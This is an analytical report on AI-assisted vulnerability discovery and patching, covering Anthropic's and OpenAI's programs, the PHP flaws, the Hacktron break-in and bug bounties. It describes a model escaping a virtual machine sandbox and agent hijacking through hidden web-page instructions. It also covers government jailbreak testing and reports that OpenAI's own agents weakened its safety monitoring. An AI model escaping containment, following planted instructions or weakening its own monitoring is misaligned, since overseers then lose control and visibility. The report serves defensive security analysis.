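Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source software on its public dashboard as of November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly without the firms' review, and had patched 629 of the flaws.

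Anthropic publishes much more about this search than OpenAI does about its sprint, so outsiders can find problems in the numbers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger of findings. The dashboard at that time counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same findings that severely. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

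The 94.2% figure also needs care, because the firms count a bug as real even if the maintainers already know about it or see no reason to fix it. Curl's maintainers received five findings from Mythos. According to Garrity, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to refute the firms' figure, but they show that a maintainer can be much stricter. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches a more reliable measure.

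The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Both complaints are somewhat weaker now, because there are more patches and Anthropic publishes a flaw's details once its disclosure period ends. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's totals can't settle that, because they don't show what another model would have found in the same projects with the same budget.

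### Companies that search their own software

Anthropic reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the newer model may not account for the whole increase. But the result shows that a large project can handle hundreds of AI-found flaws if its own engineers fix them.

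Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, searched its most important systems with the same model. It found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team considered the false-positive rate better than human testers'. Anthropic did not give the rate or say how many of the bugs Cloudflare had fixed. Ramp's total of about 100 fixes in six days is smaller but more useful, because it is a count of repairs.

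Google's Chrome browser illustrates why a company might search continuously. OpenAI researchers reported five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Developers fixed three within days of introducing them. An annual search might have left those three in use for months.

Companies can patch vulnerabilities quickly when they own the code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as open-source maintainers have patched from Anthropic's reports in about a year. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to these customers fixing their own software, which companies also do in internal sprints.

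Such a search should include the software that keeps AI agents contained. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that companies often use to isolate agents. According to Trail of Bits, it escaped three times, the last time by finding three previously unknown flaws and combining them into one attack. OpenAI's Defense Factory also relies on isolated environments, and a flaw in the isolation could expose everything the agents are not supposed to reach.

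### More findings than people can fix

The two open-source programs both lose most of their findings somewhere between discovery and repair:

| Stage | Anthropic's search | Patch the Planet |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 | Not published |
| Reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 2,055 |
| Fixes that maintainers accepted | 629 | 472 |
| Accepted fixes as a share of reports | 12% | 23% |

Patch the Planet may do better because its engineers write many of the patches themselves. But its issues may also be easier to fix, so the table isn't a fair comparison.

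The backlog of unpatched flaws that Anthropic has reported is growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reports and 97 patches as of May 22. Between then and November 2, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 flaws would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported no more. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are wrong and Anthropic probably misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

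Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. The firms it works with have to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report that a busy maintainer can use. A delay in review can waste all the work on a flaw. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Writing the fix then takes somebody who knows the code, and few people do. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can include only patched flaws, so the typical wait is probably longer.

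AI can speed up repairs too. Trail of Bits uses Codex to adapt fixes to older versions of a program that people still run, cutting the time per fix from days to hours. But people still review these fixes, and producing patches faster puts more pressure on the organizations that have to install them.

A bank, for example, has to test each update before installing it, since a bad one could stop payments. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. By September, The Stack's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* was describing patching as harder to manage every month.

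### The PHP flaws

In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs on more than 70% of websites. According to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, the researchers found the flaws through Patch the Planet, and OpenAI and the security company Wiz later verified them. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on a web server without logging in. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, even a website whose own code was secure could be vulnerable.

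The PHP Foundation said that a shortage of specialists and the need for consensus had delayed work on fixing one of the flaws for months, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). The companies involved tried to keep both flaws secret until the patches were ready, and planned to disclose them on October 22.

Information about the flaws became public on October 20. The Hacker News reported that details had leaked, while EconoTimes mentioned only the flaws' catalog numbers. Even a vague warning can help an attacker. PHP's source code is public, so anyone who learns that it contains a critical flaw can use AI agents to look for the flaw. In the university network study, after the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints, it found flaws it had previously missed.

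PHP's developers released the patches at about 14:00 UTC on October 21, a day early. Many websites had gone offline to wait for them. Server operators still spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026) reported that the US government's cybersecurity agency urged organizations to inventory their PHP systems and patch them immediately.

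*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the case as a success in which advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, since Calif found them in August. But InfoQ reported that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches, and therefore about three days before the leak. Somebody had either found a flaw independently or heard about it early. The defenders had a head start of about two months and used nearly all of it to prepare the patches.

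Since the patches, attackers have broken into systems including Palo Alto Networks devices, and millions of servers remained vulnerable, according to OffSeq. OffSeq collects threat reports from other sources, so its server count is probably rough.

WordPress, a program for building websites, had a similar emergency in July that required less work from website owners. Its developers fixed two flaws that attackers could combine to run code on a server, and the release notes mentioned forced automatic updates, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). But many PHP servers depend on an administrator or hosting company to install the new version.

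### The defender's window

OpenAI's argument about the defender's window is right only if the best models are some months ahead of open-weight models, defenders get more out of AI than attackers because they can see their own code and systems, and defenders deploy the fixes before attackers catch up.

#### The lead over open-weight models

Brockman put the lead at a few months and expected another capable open-weight model by the end of August. Anthropic predicted in May that many companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview. These are informed estimates, but OpenAI and Anthropic both sell restricted models and benefit if customers feel rushed.

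The best models' lead over open-weight models depends on the task. It may be small on simple targets and still large on difficult ones. The Decoder's headline about the tests on The Last Ones was that open-weight models now match the best. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the leader in those tests, failed on the much harder Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved.

Attackers also don't always need the best model. When a maintainer publishes a patch, the change shows roughly where the flaw was. Working out how to exploit it used to take an expert hours. Now an attacker can ask an ordinary AI model to explain the change, and PentesterLab (2026) argues that trying this costs almost nothing. A lead in AI models helps defenders find unknown flaws but gives little protection once a patch is public.

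GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox during one of OpenAI's safety evaluations, and Mozilla patched it two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Contestants then withdrew five of the six registered attempts on Firefox, which OpenAI attributes to the patch. If OpenAI is right, several contestants had probably found the same flaw as the model.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rejected the idea that the defender's window justifies building stronger models as fast as possible. He wants powerful AI for defense but wrote that the need for it must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

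#### Seeing one's own code

This advantage applies to private software but mostly disappears for open-source software, which attackers can read as easily as defenders. Maintainers know their projects best, but an attacker with a lot of computing power may be able to search far more of the code than they can. Nearly every company uses some open-source software, so it has to defend more than its private code.

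A company's access to its own systems also gives it little advantage over an intruder if it hasn't examined them. The server operators who had to find out whether they used PHP could have inspected their own machines, but many had not done so in time. Reviewing code also doesn't reveal leaked credentials like those in the Hugging Face attack. Brockman therefore recommends giving security agents access to infrastructure settings as well as code, and OpenAI's sprint began with an inventory.

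#### Deploying fixes in time

The argument is weakest on how quickly flaws get fixed. The aiohttp maintainers needed only hours, and Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws for one release. But the PHP patches arrived after the first recorded attack, and most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported are still unpatched. If attackers are four months behind and a flaw takes six months to fix, they have two months to find it before it is fixed.

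A more intensive search can even make software less secure for a while, because each report tells a few more people about an unfixed flaw, and one of them may leak it or have their email hacked. But the flaw existed before the report, and attackers may eventually find it without help. That is a good reason to keep searching, but also to report the most serious flaws first and not send maintainers more reports than they can handle.

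Defenders can also protect a system before they patch it. In an open letter, OpenAI recommends "compensating controls" where a patch would disrupt an essential service. A hospital could disconnect an old server from the internet or block the type of request that triggers the flaw. These controls can fail if an attacker finds another way to reach the server, so OpenAI also asks organizations to verify that they work.

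OpenAI is in a better position than most because it can deploy fixes to its own servers without waiting for a volunteer or a customer. For shared software, it still has to wait for the maintainers unless its engineers can write a temporary fix. With an up-to-date inventory from the sprint, they would at least know which servers need the fix.

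## What outside researchers, reporters and known breaches show

OpenAI can fix flaws in its own servers quickly once someone finds them. Since 2025, outsiders have found several serious flaws that the company's staff had missed. Some worked at OpenAI's invitation, while others chose their own targets and reported what they found.

### Government testers and SpecterOps

In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites for its users. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could sometimes have used them to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

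CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following their instructions, for example by hiding them in a web page the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

A sprint could easily discard flaws like these. If an agent tests each one separately, the attack fails and the finding gets low priority. CAISI's team succeeded partly because it knew both ordinary computer security and the weaknesses of AI agents. It also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for flaws, which is mildly encouraging for Cathedral's work with OpenAI's models.

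From May 2025, the UK's AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of its models and looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to product fixes and others to further training of the software that detects harmful requests. AISI also found configuration mistakes that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

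OpenAI gave AISI much more access than an attacker would have, including unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A real attacker would therefore have had much more trouble finding some of the flaws, but the access helped AISI find them quickly, which was the purpose.

The two teams met roughly every week. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and AISI attacked them again. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system and set off many alarms while developing them. This is better evidence of improvement than a count of fixes, because the same testers found the same task harder. The account comes from OpenAI, though it says AISI also considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Cathedral and OpenAI could also work in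 rounds and publish how much longer the second successful attack took than the first.

Much less is public about SpecterOps, one of the established security firms that signed OpenAI's open letter. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025), OpenAI announced that SpecterOps was continuously simulating attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. OpenAI does not seem to have published any findings from this work. Hiring a good red team did not keep everyone out, but it would be unfair to blame SpecterOps for every flaw that others found later, because a red team follows the routes that lead to its goal and ignores the rest.

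### Hacktron's break-in

On July 25, 2026, researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron, a small security start-up, took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach the company's internal code. They had begun examining the software behind OpenAI's public help forum two days earlier. They describe the break-in in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026).

The attack combined two flaws. The first was in an outdated image-processing component of Discourse, the discussion software from another company that the forum runs on, and it gave the researchers control of the forum. The second was a configuration mistake in OpenAI's own sign-in system, which people also use to log in to the forum. It let the researchers get from the forum into ChatGPT and Codex accounts.

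Anyone who logged in to the forum could have lost control of their accounts, which users can connect to other services, such as GitHub, Slack and email. The researchers could therefore have targeted far more than code, but they stopped after using an employee's Codex to submit a harmless change to OpenAI's main code repository as proof.

It is less clear how much secret material was within reach. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI's own review found only limited reading of private code and of information about it, according to *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (吕, 2026), and the repository did not contain model weights. The two accounts are compatible, since the researchers stopped early. (Deutscher dates the break-in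 to June, but the researchers' hour-by-hour timeline puts it in July.)

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that the researchers' first exploit, developed with Claude Opus 4.8, worked on their own copy of the forum software but failed on the live forum because of an extra protection. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which quickly found a way around that protection, and the attack succeeded even though OpenAI's forum had not changed. A sprint's results can likewise become outdated when a new model is released, even if the code stays the same.

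#### Would a sprint have found these flaws?

OpenAI's previous sprint came too late to prevent the break-in. The company reassigned a quarter of its engineers in August, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). That date also makes it more likely that the 25% and the 250 people in OpenAI's figures refer to the same sprint. 吕, citing Brockman, writes that the engineers found and fixed some serious problems, but doesn't say whether any of them resembled Hacktron's.

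Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, argues that a competent security program should have handled both weaknesses routinely. This seems right about the sign-in system, because OpenAI owned it and its agents could have checked what someone who controlled the forum could reach. A threat model for the forum should include that check.

The outdated component would have been harder to catch. Its developers had corrected the mistake a year earlier but had not described the change as a security fix, so a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities could have missed it. The forum also ran on another company's servers. OpenAI's inventory might have listed the forum's address, but OpenAI's agents probably could not have scanned those servers or copied them exactly.

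OpenAI could have made that flaw much less dangerous, even without finding it, by limiting forum logins to the forum. The researchers would then have controlled little beyond the discussion site. According to 吕, OpenAI has since narrowed what these logins allow and revoked the affected ones.

On November 6, OpenAI announced that Hacktron would test OpenAI's connections with outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). This work is separate from the sprint with Cathedral and addresses a real risk. In May, Hackread reported that a malicious add-on for Codex with 27,000 weekly downloads was stealing the tokens that keep developers logged in to OpenAI. Searching OpenAI's code would not reveal such an add-on, because the add-on is not part of that code.

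### What a bug report can earn

Hacktron reported the break-in through OpenAI's bug bounty and received $6,500. OpenAI said the award covered only the flaw in its own system, because the program's rules explicitly excluded the forum. The exclusion makes sense legally, since OpenAI can't simply let strangers attack another company's servers. But researchers who follow the rules won't test the excluded systems, and criminals can still attack them. Those systems need some other kind of test, such as the one Hacktron is now doing.

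Two months after that payment, OpenAI raised most of its rewards. Pogorelec reported that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base reward for exceptional critical flaws is still capped at $100,000, up from $20,000 before March 2025. The increase therefore mainly benefits people who find serious but not extraordinary flaws, which are presumably much more common.

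Bonuses can raise the largest reward from $100,000 to $172,000, an increase of 72%. If the same percentage is available for a $30,000 reward, the calculation is:

$30,000 × 1.72 = $51,600

Few researchers are likely to get the full bonus. According to Schock, the maximum combines bonuses for quality, loyalty and temporary campaigns. A researcher would need an excellent report, a place in the highest of five loyalty tiers and a flaw in whatever OpenAI's current campaign covers, usually a new feature. A first-time reporter who finds a severe flaw in an old system would get less.

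OpenAI also applies the new rates to reports it has not yet rewarded, and pays the difference on rewards from the 30 days before the announcement. Hacktron's September 1 reward was too old to qualify.

The quality bonus is for reports with reliable proof that an attack works. Such proof saves engineers a lot of time, and bounty programs have had trouble with reports that lack it. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its program into a public and a private one. A bonus rewards good reports but doesn't penalize bad ones, so somebody can still have an AI model write 100 weak reports and hope that OpenAI pays for one.

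Independent researchers told the *New York Times* that they had found bugs exposing OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have let them see internal code and users' ChatGPT conversations. They said OpenAI initially disregarded their findings, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The Straits Times carried the same article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), with a summary that includes OpenAI's reply that it acts promptly on reported issues.

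Hacktron's experience at least partly supports OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report, and the researchers praised its speed. However, they had also contacted friends at OpenAI directly. A researcher without such contacts might have had to wait in the same queue as the weak reports, even with an equally serious finding. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how long it typically takes to respond to a valid report and how often it initially rejects one.

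### Why a second team is informative

A second team's results can also help OpenAI estimate how many flaws remain, by the method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose the first team finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same. If the searches are independent, the second team should find about the same share of the first team's flaws as of all N flaws in the system:

m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N, and therefore N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

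In an invented example, OpenAI's agents find 80 flaws and an outside team finds 60, with 16 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 80 × 60 / 16 = 300 flaws. The teams have found 124 different ones, so about 176 remain unfound.

Now suppose both teams use the same AI model, and it can recognize only 120 of the 300 flaws. The first team finds 80 of those 120, and the second finds 60. Even if the teams work separately, they will have about 40 flaws in common, because both are searching the same smaller group:

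| | Independent searches | Both teams limited by the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the system | 300 | 300 |
| Found by the first team | 80 | 80 |
| Found by the second team | 60 | 60 |
| Found by both | 16 | 40 |
| Estimated total | 300 | 120 |
| Estimated number still undiscovered | 176 | 20 |
| Actual number still undiscovered | 176 | 200 |

If Cathedral and OpenAI's own agents used the same model, OpenAI would think it had nearly finished when two-thirds of the flaws remained, because the formula would estimate only the number of flaws that model can recognize. The real effect would probably be smaller, since people can find flaws that a model misses, as CAISI's testers did. Even so, a large overlap between Cathedral's findings and those of OpenAI's agents would not prove that few flaws remain.

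The formula depends on some other assumptions too:

- **All flaws are about equally easy to find.** In practice, both teams will find the easy ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.
- **Both teams search the same systems.** If one searches ChatGPT and the other searches the research computers, they will have nothing in common even if each finds every flaw.
- **The systems don't change in between.** If OpenAI fixes the first team's flaws before the second team starts, the overlap is zero and the formula has no answer.
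- **The teams can tell when two reports describe the same flaw.** False positives have to be gone as well, or they will count as flaws that only one team found.

The third assumption is hard to meet in a sprint, which is meant to fix things quickly. OpenAI could keep unrepaired copies of a few systems for the second team, or have both teams search at the same time.

Chance also affects the estimate. Even if the two teams in the example searched independently, they could easily have had 12 flaws in common instead of 16, which would have made the estimate 400, or 20, which would have made it 240. For a small system where each team finds only five or six flaws, the estimate would be little better than a guess.

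Hacktron's researchers broke into OpenAI's systems through a weakness they used Claude to find. OpenAI could make its searches more independent by asking some outsiders to use another company's model, as Hacktron did, or no model at all. It would understandably hesitate to send its source code to a competitor. An open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that problem, though it might find fewer flaws. Models from different companies may miss some of the same flaws, because they probably learned from much of the same public code.

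### Warnings from employees

The five people who told Reuters about broad access to code and unreviewed test environments also said that employees had raised their concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board. Some of those employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology, and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

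The main complaint was about the repository that Hacktron later reached, where OpenAI kept most of its code. The code's size and complexity may once have protected it, because an intruder would have needed a long time to find anything valuable. But as AsiaOne points out, AI agents can now search through it. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the program is working. Hacktron's break-in partly supports both sides, because an employee's account gave the researchers a way into the main repository, but they did not reach any model weights.

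The *New York Times* reported that months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees wrote to executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to continue as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the company added no new security measures. The reporters had seen the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than anonymous recollections alone.

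The employees had already identified the problem, so a search for unknown flaws would not have helped. A sprint might have helped, because it gives people time and permission to fix known problems. But it would have had to include the test environments, and the executives who wanted to keep to the release schedule would have had to agree to it. The August sprint and the pauses in research show that AI leaders can put security ahead of speed, at least for a few weeks after a serious incident, though Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

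Staff can also be a threat. In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, the engineer had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Software agents won't find a hidden recorder, but they could check whether an internal AI tool shows employees documents they have no reason to see, a flaw much like the one in the online shop's invoices.

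### Stolen credentials and weakened monitoring

In 2026, attackers compromised two employees' devices and stole credential material from OpenAI's code repositories, according to a brief summary on the page of SecurityWeek's article *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The summary omits how the attackers got onto the devices and what the stolen credentials gave access to.

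A sprint could probably have reduced the damage. Even traditional scanners can find many passwords and keys in code, and engineers can then remove and replace them. If the repositories had contained no working credentials, the thieves would have gotten much less. Agents could also have checked which systems each credential opened and whether it needed access to all of them.

The sprints might not have prevented the attack on the devices. OpenAI's descriptions of the Defense Factory are mostly about services and their code, and say little about employees' laptops. An engineer's computer can also be infected between sprints by software that was safe a week earlier. OpenAI had a related problem in the spring, when it downloaded a compromised version of Axios, a widely used software package unrelated to the news outlet of the same name. Hackread reported that OpenAI then replaced the certificates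 that tell Mac computers an app really comes from the company. Continuous checks of new software are more likely to stop such an attack than a sprint once every few months.

OpenAI has also disclosed that some of its own AI agents weakened its safety monitoring. A sprint could have revealed that agents had permission to change the monitoring, and engineers could then have revoked that permission. A sprint would have been less likely to catch an agent weakening the monitoring, because an agent might do this only during a particular task that nobody repeats in a test. To catch this, OpenAI needs a separate system that the agents can't change and that alerts staff when monitoring stops or becomes less strict.

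Outsiders hear about only some breaches. In early 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees held internal discussions and stole details about the design of the company's AI technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of the breach only from the press, more than a year later (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). If no breach becomes public in the months after the next sprint, that will be weak evidence that the sprint worked, because OpenAI may have kept a breach private or not noticed it.
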